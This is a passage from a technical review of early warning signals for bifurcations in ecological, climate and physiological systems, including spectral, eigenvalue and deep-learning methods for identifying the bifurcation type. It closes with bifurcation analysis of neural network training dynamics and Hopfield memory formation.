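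A common remedy is to track the combination of variables that fluctuates most, but this can fail too. In a plankton model that Morr and colleagues studied, this method selects the predators, which fluctuate widely but remain stable, even though the prey are losing stability. The prey's variance also falls, because the noise is proportional to their shrinking population. Morr and colleagues instead estimate the whole matrix of slopes and the noise separately. Vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from the past values of all the variables, is meant to do the same.

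Disease surveillance has a similar problem. The formula N/R₀ describes prevalence, the number of people infected at one time, but health agencies usually record incidence, the number of new cases per week or month. Southall and colleagues explain that new cases over a short interval approximately follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The variance of incidence therefore falls as a disease disappears, while the variance of prevalence rises. *Prospects for detecting early warning signals in discrete event sequence data* compares the two variances in simulations of elimination and emergence.

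### Jumps that come too early

A system with an unstable state nearby may jump before the warning signals have grown. In the escape-time formula exp(2H/σ²), the barrier height H is μ²/4 for a subcritical pitchfork and, along the radius, for a subcritical Hopf. In the table, a jump counts as likely once the exponent falls to 5, which corresponds to waits of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 time units. The table shows how far the system is from the bifurcation at that point and how much the variance has grown since |μ| = 1.

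| Noise σ | Fold: distance | Fold: variance growth | Subcritical pitchfork: distance | Subcritical pitchfork: variance growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 17-fold | 0.032 | 32-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 3.8-fold | 0.32 | 3.2-fold |

Stronger noise makes fluctuations easier to see but leaves less of a trend before the jump. In the extreme case, the control parameter does not move and chance alone causes the transition. Ditlevsen and Johnsen concluded in 2010 that this was true of 25 abrupt climate changes during the last glacial period, after finding no slowing in ice-core records. Boettiger and colleagues, who review the work, note that a later study contradicted it.

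Chance transitions also distort tests on historical records. Researchers often choose a record because it ended in a collapse, then look for signals before the collapse. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this to *People v. Collins*, in which the California Supreme Court overturned a guilty verdict in 1968. The prosecution had argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. But a large city may contain several people who match, so this figure is not the probability that a matching person is innocent.

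To measure the bias, Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a threshold. In the version they illustrate, the population settles at about 504 individuals and the threshold is about 250. All conditions stayed constant, so no bifurcation was approaching, yet 266 of 1,000 populations collapsed by chance. They measured the trends in variance and autocorrelation just before each collapse. Many of these trends were far more strongly positive than those in a random sample of the same simulations.

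This happens because a population under a strong pull towards equilibrium can cross the threshold only through a quick run of losses. Successive values in that run resemble one another and lie far from the mean, which raises both statistics in the last window without any slowing down. Boettiger and Hastings argue that the populations' later collapse does not make the warning correct, because a return to equilibrium was still more likely at the time of the forecast.

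Cutting the record earlier would remove the bias only if the equilibrium were known, and it would also discard part of the signal before a real fold. Fitting a simple model of an approaching fold worked better, finding no significant drift towards a bifurcation in any of the 266 cases, though Boettiger and Hastings do not claim that this method is immune to the bias. Replicated experiments, such as those on water fleas and yeast, avoid the bias because researchers keep every replicate, whether or not it collapses. Detection is hard even without selection. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* finds that variance and autocorrelation can be unreliable even in the best case, and recommends calculating the false alarm rate for each rate of correct alarms.

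### Global bifurcations

The recovery rate falls before a local bifurcation, even if the fall is hidden, but it need not fall before a global one. Hastings and Wysham argued in *Regime shifts in ecological systems can occur with no warning* (2010) that nonlinear interactions combined with environmental variability often leave a system without a smooth potential, the landscape of valleys and hilltops. The usual indicators rely on a smooth valley flattening, so they have no basis in such a system.

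Boettiger and colleagues describe a model food chain whose three species migrate among six patches and coexist on a chaotic attractor. The chain loses its top predator without any change in variance, and skewness gives no warning either. In a second model, one species spreads among eight patches and switches between wild oscillations and regular cycles while every parameter, including the noise, stays fixed.

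Hastings and Wysham's models were ecological, but UC Davis' *Climate tipping points may arrive without warning says top forecaster* presented the work as news about the climate. The models disprove the claim that shifts always give warning, but they do not establish how common shifts without warning are in ecosystems, let alone in the climate.

Boettiger and colleagues also describe vegetation that spreads across a landscape. Each patch has its own fold, but the patches influence one another. Once rainfall passes a value called the Maxwell point, a local disturbance grows outwards and converts the whole landscape. Individual patches may still be far from their folds and recover quickly from small disturbances, so someone measuring recovery would conclude that the landscape was safe.

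Borsboom, Waldorp and colleagues look for alternative warning signals that don't rely on noise. They search the regular or chaotic motion itself for signs that a cycle is about to turn chaotic or that one chaotic state is about to give way to another.

### Are folds a special case?

Dutta, Sharma and Abbott (2017), in *Robustness of early warning signals for catastrophic and non-catastrophic transitions*, tested the signals in the pasture models of Kéfi and colleagues, but made the noise proportional to the population and red, meaning that each disturbance resembles the one before. In each run, the control parameter crossed its range in 1,000 time units, with one measurement per unit. They tried about 400 combinations of noise strength and correlation for each model.

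Variance and autocorrelation both rose consistently before the fold. Only autocorrelation rose consistently before the transcritical bifurcation, and only variance did before the Hopf. Each signal rose in half of the combinations or fewer before the pitchfork. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the signals work well for folds and that other transitions need other methods.

In theory, recovery slows before all four types, and the variance grows more steeply before the other three than before a fold. This is compatible with Dutta and colleagues' findings because the theory compares the types under the same weak, additive noise without memory, whereas they changed the noise. The effect of that change depends on where the equilibrium moves. In the transcritical model, the population goes to zero and the noise disappears with it, so the law σ²μ/2 predicts what they found, a rise in autocorrelation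 but not in variance. In the fold model, the vegetation is still at about half its initial level when it collapses, so the noise strength drops only about 3.4-fold, too little to offset a recovery rate that goes to zero.

The Hopf result needs another explanation, because the cycle takes about 48 time units and, with one measurement per unit, the cosine formula gives an autocorrelation that approaches 0.99. Part of the trouble may be that the control parameter, the carrying capacity, starts at 0.1. The model's equations have a transcritical bifurcation at 1, where the grazers first establish themselves. The recovery rate reaches zero there, climbs to about 0.1 at a carrying capacity of 1.6, and falls to zero again at the Hopf bifurcation at 2.6. A single trend across the whole record therefore combines the approaches to two different bifurcations.

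The noise was also redder in some models than in others. Its memory lasted 0.01 to 0.03 time units in the fold model, 0.1 to 0.3 in the Hopf and pitchfork models, and 0.1 to 1.9 in the transcritical model. With one measurement per time unit, the fold's noise had practically no memory. Memory raises the autocorrelation from the start, which leaves less room for a trend. In the linear equation, as k falls from 1 to 0.1, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 without memory, but only from 0.74 to 0.96 with a memory of one time unit. Some of the fold's advantage may therefore come from the noise settings. *Quantifying resilience and the risk of regime shifts under strong correlated noise* (2022) also found most of the common indicators unreliable under such noise, except autocorrelation after removal of the seasonal cycle.

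When Dutta and colleagues repeated the runs with memoryless noise, still proportional to the population, both signals usually rose before all four types of bifurcation. That agrees with the slowing but not with the variance law for the transcritical model, which predicts a fall in variance. The signals also rose surprisingly often in a control model with no transition. The significance test may be partly responsible, because it treats successive windows as independent although they share most of their data. Under both kinds of noise, the signals often rose before a bifurcation that involves no slowing down.

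Dutta and colleagues advise establishing that a fold exists before relying on the signals, and Boettiger and colleagues call this a necessary condition. It is not sufficient, because the predators in Boerlijst and colleagues' model can collapse at a fold with little or no warning. A manager would also have to know which groups the disturbances affect and whether the monitored group moves along the slow direction.

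## Reading the type before the transition, 2020 to 2026

Variance and lag-1 autocorrelation each reduce a whole record to a single number. Since 2020, several groups have tried to extract enough from the same record to tell which bifurcation is coming. Most of their methods still rely on the linear equation, so they can separate only types whose linear equations differ.

### A peak in the power spectrum

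Before a fold, transcritical or pitchfork bifurcation, the power spectrum has a single peak at zero frequency, with power σ²/(k² + Ω²) at frequency Ω. Bury, Bauch and Anand (2020), in *Detecting and distinguishing tipping points using spectral early warning signals*, set this beside the formula for a Hopf bifurcation with rotation frequency ω:

power = (σ²/2)·[1/((Ω − ω)² + k²) + 1/((Ω + ω)² + k²)].

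When k is small, this curve peaks near ω.

The method estimates the spectrum in a sliding window and fits three curves to it: one with a single peak at zero frequency, the Hopf curve, and a flat line for noise without memory. It scores each curve with Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which measures fit and adds a penalty for each extra parameter, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one.

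Bury and colleagues tested this on a simulated population that breeds in separate generations. Heavier harvesting leads the population to a fold, while faster growth leads it to a period doubling, where numbers begin to alternate between high and low. The Hopf curve fits the period doubling, with its peak at a period of two generations. In 98 of 100 runs of each scenario, the correct curve had the largest weight more than 100 generations before the bifurcation.

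The height of the peak can also serve as a warning signal, because it grows as 1/k² while the variance grows as 1/k. In the fold scenario, the noise weakened as the population shrank, and the variance showed no consistent trend. Bury and colleagues compared the two signals by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a run approaching a bifurcation scores higher than a run under constant conditions, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the fold, peak height had an AUC of 0.83 and variance had an AUC of 0.53. Lag-1 autocorrelation did better than either, but an analyst has to know beforehand whether to expect it to rise or fall.

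They also analysed an experiment in which rotifers feed on algae in a continuously diluted culture. The system has two Hopf bifurcations, one at a low dilution rate and one at a high rate, and the Hopf curve had the largest weight near both. Before the first bifurcation, the peak implied a period of about 19 days, close to the period of the cycles that appeared beyond it. Some of these records had just over 25 measurements.

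The method is less reliable further from the bifurcation. The Hopf formula is the sum of two peaks, at ω and −ω, which merge into one peak at zero when k exceeds about 1.7ω. For a coming 12-month cycle, they merge when a disturbance dies away in less than about 1.1 months. Such a system settles before it rotates enough for the oscillation to be visible, so its spectrum can be mistaken for that of a system approaching a fold.

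### Eigenvalues and the unit circle

Other methods estimate the eigenvalues themselves. Over a measurement interval Δt, the linear equation multiplies a deviation by

m = exp(−kΔt)·(cos ωΔt ± i·sin ωΔt).

The equilibrium is stable while m lies inside the unit circle, the circle of radius 1 around zero in the complex plane. At a fold, transcritical or pitchfork bifurcation, m reaches the circle at +1, and at a period doubling it does so at −1. At a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, the counterpart of the Hopf in systems that change in steps, a complex pair reaches the circle elsewhere.

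In *Anticipating the occurrence and type of critical transitions*, Grziwotz, Chang and colleagues (2023) track this number from a single variable and call their estimate the dynamical eigenvalue. They describe the state at each moment by the current measurement and several earlier ones, which stand in for the unmeasured variables. Within a sliding window, they predict the next state with a linear regression that gives more weight to past states similar to the current one. The coefficients form a matrix of slopes, and its largest eigenvalue is the estimate. They choose the window length, the number of past values and the spacing between them by how well the regression predicts.

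The estimated eigenvalue approached +1 in the first of three test models, Noy-Meir's pasture. It approached −1 in the Hénon map, a standard two-variable example, and the unit circle as a complex pair in a model of grazers and vegetation. Its absolute value came close to 1 at the bifurcation when noise was weak or moderate. Under strong noise it stopped short of 1, but it still rose and indicated the correct type. Having a known threshold of 1 gives the method an advantage over variance, which has no fixed value at which a transition is due.

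Grziwotz and colleagues also slowly increased the growth rate in a version of the eight-patch model in which Hastings and Wysham had found no warning. The estimate from one patch rose only a little, but the estimate from all eight patches together reached the unit circle and indicated a period doubling.

The absolute value almost reached 1 before the transition in five real records, including those of light-stressed cyanobacteria, cells losing their oxygen supply and the 1996 blackouts in western North America. Variance and autocorrelation failed as warning signals in the oxygen experiment. All five records ended in a transition, so they cannot show how often the method gives false alarms.

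Even a perfect estimate of the eigenvalue can leave the type of bifurcation ambiguous. Grziwotz and colleagues interpret an eigenvalue reaching +1 as a fold, but it also reaches +1 at transcritical and pitchfork bifurcations. The point where it reaches the unit circle also depends on the measurement interval. For a Hopf bifurcation with a 12-month cycle, that point is 0.87 ± 0.5i in monthly data, −1 in half-yearly data (as in a period doubling) and +1 in yearly data (as in a fold).

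### When the slowest rate is the wrong one to watch

Vector autoregression uses several measured variables. Hobden, Ritchie and Ashwin (2026), in *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression*, fit

Xₙ₊₁ = c + A·Xₙ + noise,

where Xₙ lists all the variables at step n and A is a matrix. The matrix of slopes is then ln(A)/Δt, or about (A − I)/Δt for a short interval, where I is the identity matrix. They calculate all of its eigenvalues, and obtain error bars by drawing 1,000 random versions of A from within its estimated uncertainty.

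The method was tested on three simulated two-variable systems. In the first, which approached a fold, it tracked the leading eigenvalue towards zero. The autocorrelation of one variable followed a similar course, but that of the other showed no trend, so an analyst monitoring only one variable would have had to choose the right one.

The second system approached a subcritical Hopf bifurcation. The method usually found a pair of eigenvalues with equal real parts, which is correct, but early in the record it sometimes returned two different real eigenvalues. At that stage the recovery rate was about 2.25 and the rotation frequency 0.3, so a disturbance turned through only about 8 degrees in one recovery time. Autocorrelation also rose clearly in this system. Hobden and colleagues attribute this to a window much longer than the cycle, but with their settings the window covers at most 25 time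 units and a cycle takes 21. The short sampling interval explains the rise better, because rotation over 0.1 time units is negligible and the cosine factor in the autocorrelation therefore stays close to one.

The third system has a fast variable x and a slow variable y:

εx′ = y − x²(1 + x)

y′ = μ − x

With ε = 0.01, x changes about a hundred times faster than y. As μ falls to zero, the system meets a singular Hopf bifurcation, in which a fast and a slow eigenvalue merge into a complex pair shortly before stability is lost. The equations give these recovery rates:

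| μ | Slower rate | Faster rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.79 | 127 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 17 |
| 0.088 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product of the two rates stays at 100 until they merge, so the slower one must rise as the faster one falls. For more than three quarters of the approach to the bifurcation, the system recovers from small disturbances faster and faster. Recovery starts to slow only below μ ≈ 0.088. Hobden and colleagues found that the leading eigenvalue and the autocorrelation both gave a false impression of growing stability, while the faster rate declined throughout.

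They suggest extrapolating that faster rate to estimate when the system will tip, and warn that the estimate will be early. A straight line through its values at μ = 0.4 and μ = 0.2 reaches zero at μ ≈ 0.07. In their simulation, that line would put the bifurcation about 14 time units too early in an approach lasting 80.

Estimating the extra eigenvalues requires fitting more coefficients, so the method needs more data for the same precision. A slow trend in the record can also produce a spurious stable eigenvalue.

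### Classifiers trained on simulations

Another approach is to train a neural network on records whose bifurcation type is already known. Nobody has measured thousands of collapsing ecosystems, so the training records have to come from simulations. A 2021 classifier trained on simulations of randomly generated differential equations recognised transitions in real climate, geological and thermoacoustic data. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to systems that change in steps, such as insect generations or heartbeats.

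The training data came from simulations of 10,000 models for each of five bifurcation types: period doubling, Neimark–Sacker, fold, transcritical and pitchfork. Each model combined a normal form with noise and random higher-order terms, up to the tenth power. Each was simulated twice, once with the control parameter moving towards the bifurcation and once with it fixed. The training set contained all 50,000 runs with a moving parameter and 10,000 of the runs with a fixed one.

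Bury and colleagues trained one network on the middle parts of these records and another on the final parts. They measured both by the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. The first network scored 0.66 and the second 0.85 at identifying the type of bifurcation in unseen simulations. On the easier task of predicting whether any bifurcation was coming, they scored 0.79 and 0.97.

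The classifier recognised period doublings, Neimark–Sacker bifurcations and folds well, but often confused transcritical bifurcations with pitchforks. On test models from ecology and fluid dynamics, it gave these two types roughly equal probabilities. Their normal forms have the same linear term and differ only in whether the next term is x² or x³. The second network still separated them better than chance, so some trace of the non-linear terms must survive in the data near the bifurcation. The fold is probably easier to recognise because its recovery rate, unlike that of the other two, falls as the square root of the distance to the bifurcation.

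The networks' average prediction beat variance and autocorrelation overall on all five test models, each with 5,000 simulated records. Bury and colleagues also applied the classifier to clusters of chick heart cells treated with a drug that can make the interval between beats alternate, which is a period doubling. It identified the period doubling correctly in 16 of 23 records and predicted a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation in the other seven.

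Even correctly identifying the bifurcation may leave open the main practical question, whether the system will change gradually or jump. For pitchforks, period doublings and Neimark–Sacker bifurcations, Bury and colleagues chose the sign of the cubic term at random and gave both versions the same label. A network trained this way can identify a pitchfork but has not learned to distinguish a gradual one from one that ends in a jump. Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions*, came closer to addressing this question by training their network on both catastrophic and non-catastrophic transitions.

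### How steeply the variance grows

The variance grows with exponent 1/2 before a fold and 1 before the other three types, so a fitted exponent might reveal the type. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, fits the curve

variance = a(μ_c − μ)^(−γ) + b,

where γ is the exponent and μ_c the estimated bifurcation point. He calculates the variance from 100 measurements at each value of the control parameter. After eight values he fits both this curve and a straight line, and he repeats the comparison as each new value arrives. The alarm sounds when the curve beats the line by at least 10 points on a small-sample version of the AIC three times in a row.

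Masuda ran each test model 100 times. Several of the models were pasture models that Kéfi and colleagues had used. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation of the estimated bifurcation point.

| Model | Bifurcation | Alarms | True point | Estimated point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double well | Fold | 100% | 3.079 | 3.01 ± 0.30 |
| Pasture, K = 10 | Fold | 99% | 2.604 | 2.55 ± 0.09 |
| Pasture, linear grazing | Transcritical | 96% | 1 | 1.00 ± 0.14 |
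| Pasture with breeding grazers | Hopf | 100% | 2.6 | 2.38 ± 0.12 |
| Pasture, K = 2 | None | 0% | none | none |
| Steadily rising noise | None | 0% | none | none |

The last two rows are an improvement on trend statistics. In the model with steadily rising noise, Kendall's τ was 0.87, higher than in any of the models that did approach a bifurcation. An analyst relying on the trend would therefore have been most confident in warning of a transition when none was approaching. But neither control includes a near miss such as an imperfect pitchfork, whose variance curves upward for a while before it levels off.

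Predicting when a transition will occur is harder than detecting that one is approaching. Earlier alarms tend to give earlier estimates of the bifurcation point, and noise with memory spread the estimates for the double well to 3.7 ± 3.9. Zhuge, Li and Chen (2024), in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, trained a neural network solely to predict this point. The training set included fold, Hopf and transcritical bifurcations, and the network takes both the state and the control parameter's values as input. Its mean error was about 9% on simulated records and 3.8% on the cyanobacteria experiment, and it outperformed the dynamical eigenvalue in the simulations.

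The exponent was of little use for identifying the type. In one run of the double well, the fitted value was γ = 0.57, close to the theoretical 0.5, but estimates varied so much between runs that Masuda did not attempt a classification. In the earlier example of a doubling variance, the fold and transcritical curves differ by about 5%, less than the sampling error of about 14% for a variance calculated from 100 independent measurements.

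### Gradual or abrupt

Supercritical and subcritical pitchforks have the same linear equation, so none of the linear statistics can separate them. Sanders, Kuehn and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning of critical transitions*, estimate the next term as well. They fit

u′ = μu + su³,

where u is the deviation from equilibrium. A negative s means a supercritical pitchfork and a gradual change, and a positive s means a subcritical one and a jump. The procedure is ordinary least squares: divide each change in u by the time step, regress the result on u and u³, and read off the two coefficients. The estimate of μ doubles as a conventional early-warning signal.

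The test used units in which the noise strength is 1 and s is either 1 or −1. In these units, |μ| is the distance to the bifurcation relative to the noise and the non-linearity. It equals |r|/(σ√|α|) for an original equation with linear coefficient r, cubic coefficient α and noise strength σ. The simulations covered 50 distances between |μ| = 100 and |μ| = 0.1, with record lengths from 1 to 5,000 time units. Each combination had 100 simulations of each type, and the AUC measured how well the estimates of s separated the two types.

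With the longest records, the AUC was about 0.6 at |μ| = 100 and nearly perfect around |μ| = 10. Records of 100 to 500 time units could give near-perfect separation only close to the distance at which noise often causes a jump. For records shorter than 10 time units, the AUC stayed below about 0.7 over most of the range.

A short calculation explains these results. Only the part of u³ that is not proportional to u helps to determine s. For Gaussian fluctuations with variance v, the mean square of that part is 15v³ − 9v³ = 6v³. With v = 1/(2|μ|) and a record of length T, the standard error of s is

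1/√(6Tv³) = √(4|μ|³/(3T)).

At |μ| = 10 and T = 5,000 this is 0.52, while the two true values are 2 apart, giving an AUC of 0.997. At |μ| = 100 the formula gives an AUC of only 0.53. The simulated value is higher because the time step of 0.01 is as long as the recovery time there, which doubles the variance. The transition types are therefore slightly harder to tell apart at that distance than in the simulations.

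The required record length grows with the cube of the distance to the bifurcation, so doubling the distance makes it eight times as long. The next table uses this formula to give the length needed for an AUC of 0.95, though the formula is only rough for the first two rows. The last column gives the average time before noise carries a subcritical system to the edge of its basin, based on the escape-time theory that Sanders and colleagues use.

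| Distance, in absolute value | Record needed | In recovery times | Time to reach the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 29 | 5 |
| 3 | 49 | 150 | 40 |
| 4 | 115 | 460 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 225 | 1,100 | 70,000 |
| 10 | 1,800 | 18,000 | more than 10²⁰ |

Below a distance of about 3, the system will probably jump before the record is long enough to show that it can. Stronger noise makes the cubic term easier to detect, but also brings the system closer to this limit by reducing |μ|. Above the limit, there is time to collect the necessary record, but it must be long. An ecosystem that recovers from disturbances in a month would need about 38 years of observation at a distance of 4 and 1,500 years at a distance of 10, with conditions almost constant throughout.

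Observing many locations at once shortens the record needed to identify the type. Sanders and colleagues repeated the test on the Swift–Hohenberg equation, a standard model of how regular patterns such as stripes emerge from a uniform state. With 100 locations, they separated the two types well in records no longer than 20 time units. The test worked best when fluctuations of many wavelengths contributed. The extra locations also gave noise more places to start a jump, especially close to the bifurcation.

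Short records bias the estimate of s toward negative values, which indicate a gradual change. With a record of one time unit, the estimate was strongly negative for both types, so an analyst who relied on its sign would usually miss a coming jump. Sanders and colleagues acknowledge that the best dividing line may not be zero. In simulations they can compare the two groups at every possible dividing line, but someone with one record from a real lake has no second group for comparison.

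The test also gave the method the correct equation, a known equilibrium and additive noise. The regression has no u² term, which is appropriate for a symmetric system. An asymmetric system generally has a u² term, so applying the regression to its data could give a seemingly reliable value of s that has little to do with what happens at the bifurcation.

### Symmetry, zero states and larger disturbances

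With good data, linear methods can establish whether the critical eigenvalue is real or complex. If it is real, the analyst needs knowledge of the system to identify the type. The bifurcation is almost certainly a fold if the system has neither a symmetry nor a preserved zero state. A preserved zero state suggests a transcritical bifurcation, and the sign of the x² term then determines whether the change is gradual. Symmetry suggests a pitchfork, in which case the cubic term determines this.

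A complex eigenvalue indicates a Hopf bifurcation but leaves more uncertainty, because the Hopf needs no special structure and so there is no comparable shortcut to the sign of its cubic term. Sanders and colleagues have not yet extended their regression to this case. Even a supercritical result would not always be reassuring, because a singular Hopf bifurcation quickly leads to large oscillations whichever sign the term has, according to Hobden and colleagues.

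Where experiments are possible, a large push can reveal the non-linear terms more directly than years of small fluctuations. Bury and colleagues mention studies that infer the type and distance of a bifurcation from the recovery after a large disturbance. In the equation u′ = μu + su³, the cubic term is a fraction u²/|μ| of the linear one. A push halfway to the unstable state of a subcritical pitchfork raises this fraction to a quarter, so recovery starts 25% slower than the linear rate. After the same push, a supercritical system starts recovering 25% faster than that rate. However, nobody knows beforehand how far away the unstable state is, and in a subcritical system a push beyond it causes the jump.

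## Bifurcations in neural networks simple enough to solve

An analyst with measurements of a lake or a heart has to infer which type of bifurcation is coming, but some artificial neural networks are simple enough that one can derive the type from their equations. A neural network passes an input through layers of units to produce an output, and numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of error on the training data.

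### Two kinds of bifurcation in one network

During training, the weights are the state of a dynamical system. The control parameter is a setting the trainer chooses, such as the mix of data or the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). A recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, has a second dynamical system, in which the activity of the units is the state and the weights are the parameters. Because training changes the weights, it can push the activity through a bifurcation even when the trainer's settings stay fixed.

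Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025), in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, tracked bifurcations in the activity of an 81-unit network that stores each memory as a stable equilibrium. They showed the network six random patterns in rotation while its connections adapted to the units' joint activity. They then froze the weights at successive moments of training and looked for the equilibria of the activity. This made training time the single control parameter, although all 3,240 weights were changing at once.

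At first, the activity had one stable equilibrium, at zero, which lost stability in a pitchfork at time 6.5. Pitchforks are typical here because reversing the sign of every unit's activity leaves the equations unchanged. A pair of folds at time 22.9 created two more stable states, and two further pairs at about 35.9 created another four. Some memories were later lost; the network had a separate memory of the fifth pattern at time 500 but not at time 2,000. Essex and colleagues attribute forgetting to the same bifurcations as memorisation, both during training on one set of patterns and after a switch to another.

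Only the states that take part in a fold slow down near it. A memory about to vanish in a fold should therefore recover more slowly from disturbances, but existing memories need not show any sign that a new one is about to appear.

Bifurcations of activity can also disrupt training. Near a fold, the stable state is at √μ, and its slope with respect to μ is 1/(2√μ), which is 5 at μ = 0.01 and 50 at μ = 0.0001. The gradient of the loss contains this slope, so a tiny change in the weights can change the loss greatly. Kenji Doya studied such bifurcations in 1992. In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023), Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues proved for one class of recurrent networks that certain bifurcations send the gradient to infinity or to zero, and they connected these bifurcations with sudden jumps in the loss. They also found that generalised teacher forcing, a training method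 that blends the network's state at each step with a state inferred from the data, avoids some types of bifurcation entirely.

### Why gradient flow has no Hopf bifurcation

The rest of this section concerns the training dynamics. With very small steps, gradient descent becomes gradient flow,

θ′ = −∇ℓ(θ),

where θ lists all the weights and ℓ is the loss. This is the ball in thick oil again, on a landscape with one dimension per weight. The matrix of slopes has entries −∂²ℓ/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. Since the order of differentiation does not matter, the matrix is symmetric, and a symmetric real matrix has only real eigenvalues. A Hopf bifurcation needs a pair ±iω with ω different from zero, so it cannot occur, just as a ball cannot keep rolling downhill around a closed loop.

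Real training often departs from gradient flow by using momentum and finite steps, and neither of these produces a Hopf bifurcation. Momentum allows oscillations, but the real part of a complex pair of eigenvalues is then minus half the friction, so the oscillations always decay. Each finite step of size s multiplies a deviation by 1 − sh, where h is the curvature of the loss. This factor reaches −1 at h = 2/s, where a period doubling occurs. A Hopf bifurcation requires forces that are not the gradient of a single loss, as when two networks train against each other.

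Fold, transcritical and pitchfork bifurcations can still occur under gradient flow, and preserved equilibria and symmetries determine which one does, as in other systems. *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* (Alexander, 2026) analyses this for a two-layer network whose units change gradually from linear to curved responses. With a regularisation strength of 0.01, the bifurcation occurs when the curved share of the response is about 0.01 times the number of hidden units. That is about 3% with three hidden units, but with 100 it is the very end of the change from linear to curved. Networks much wider than that never reach the bifurcation.

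### One feature in two layers

In a linear network, each layer just multiplies its input by weights. The network can therefore compute only a linear function, but its training is non-linear because the weights multiply one another. In *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) solved such networks with weight decay of strength β.

Suppose that the data contain one feature, a pattern in the input that predicts a pattern in the output with strength η. A network with weights a and b in its two layers reproduces this relation with strength λ = ab. (From here on λ is this strength, not an eigenvalue.) Gradient flow on the loss ½(η − ab)² + ½β(a² + b²) gives

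a′ = b(η − ab) − βa and b′ = a(η − ab) − βb.

It follows that a² − b² shrinks at rate 2β, so the layers become balanced. Setting a = b = w leaves

w′ = (η − β)w − w³,

the supercritical pitchfork with μ = η − β. When β exceeds η, the network cannot learn the feature, and w = 0 is stable with recovery rate β − η. When β is smaller, the stable states are w = ±√(η − β), with recovery rate 2(η − β). Recovery therefore slows on both sides of β = η.

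The equation for the strength λ = w² is

λ′ = 2(η − β)λ − 2λ²,

which is transcritical, with λ never negative. The change of type comes from the squaring, which merges the two mirror-image states into one. For η = 0.8 and β = 0.79, someone who inspects the weights finds w = 0.1, and someone who inspects the output finds λ = 0.01. Both are looking at the same gradual transition.

Slowing before the feature appears would still be hard to observe in ordinary training. Most training noise arises because each step uses a small random batch of examples, in which the feature's measured strength differs from η. This noise is multiplied by w before it reaches the weights, so there is none at w = 0. The unlearned state is absorbing, like a population without infections, and the weights stay at zero without fluctuations that could reveal a slower recovery. To measure the slowing, a researcher would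 have to push the weights away from zero and time their return.

### Three or more layers

For a balanced network with L layers, the strength is λ = w^L and the equation becomes

w′ = ηw^(L−1) − w^(2L−1) − βw.

The data term in each layer's gradient is multiplied by the weights of all the other layers. When L is three or more, this term is much smaller near zero than weight decay, which is proportional to w. The slope at w = 0 is therefore −β for any η, so the unlearned state is stable for every positive β.

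For L = 3, the other equilibria satisfy β = ηw − w⁴. The right-hand side is largest where w³ = η/4, so the learned state disappears in a fold at

λ = η/4 and β = ¾η(η/4)^(1/3).

For η = 0.8, these are λ = 0.2 and β ≈ 0.351. The recovery rate of the learned state is w(4λ − η), which gives the following values:

| Weight decay β | Learned state λ | Unstable state λ | Recovery rate, unlearned | Recovery rate, learned |
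|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 1.72 |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.017 | 0.20 | 1.17 |
| 0.295 | 0.40 | 0.064 | 0.295 | 0.59 |
| 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.053 |
| 0.351 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.351 | 0 |

A trainer who raises the weight decay until the network loses the feature would see the usual slowing before a fold. Batch noise weakens but does not vanish, because w is still 0.58 at the fold. If batches differ mainly in the strength of the feature, the noise in w is proportional to w², so between β = 0.20 and β = 0.35 the variance of w rises only about 6.5-fold while the recovery rate falls 22-fold.

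Lowering β gives no such warning. As β drops from 0.40 to 0.30, the unlearned state's recovery rate also drops from 0.40 to 0.30, with no distinct change at 0.351, where a learned state becomes possible. The unlearned state loses its stability only at β = 0, when the unstable state reaches it. Near w = 0, the three-layer equation is w′ ≈ −βw + ηw², the transcritical bifurcation with its sign reversed, and the four-layer equation is w′ ≈ −βw + ηw³, the subcritical pitchfork. Both end in a jump. The hysteresis is extreme because a network that has lost the feature at 0.351 does not regain it under gradient flow at any positive weight decay.

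Even before the fold, the network's slowest recovery rate can be misleading. Ladewig and colleagues calculated every eigenvalue of the loss's curvature at these equilibria. Some are always zero, because rotating the hidden units among themselves leaves the output unchanged. Weights that the feature does not use recover at rate β, which is the slowest nonzero rate until β ≈ 0.328, where the learned state's own rate drops below it. An analyst tracking the slowest nonzero rate would therefore see recovery speed up for more than nine tenths of the way to the fold. Tracking the output strength λ avoids this problem, because small changes in the unused weights barely affect λ.

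Several features behave independently in these equations if the input and output patterns line up suitably. For feature strengths of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, the formula gives folds at weight decays of 0.441, 0.213 and 0.095, so rising weight decay removes the weakest feature first.

### Sudden learning without a bifurcation

Sudden learning does not require any change in the weight decay. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the two-layer network for β = 0, where λ′ = 2λ(η − λ). From a starting value λ₀, the solution is

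λ(t) = η/(1 + (η/λ₀ − 1)·exp(−2ηt)).

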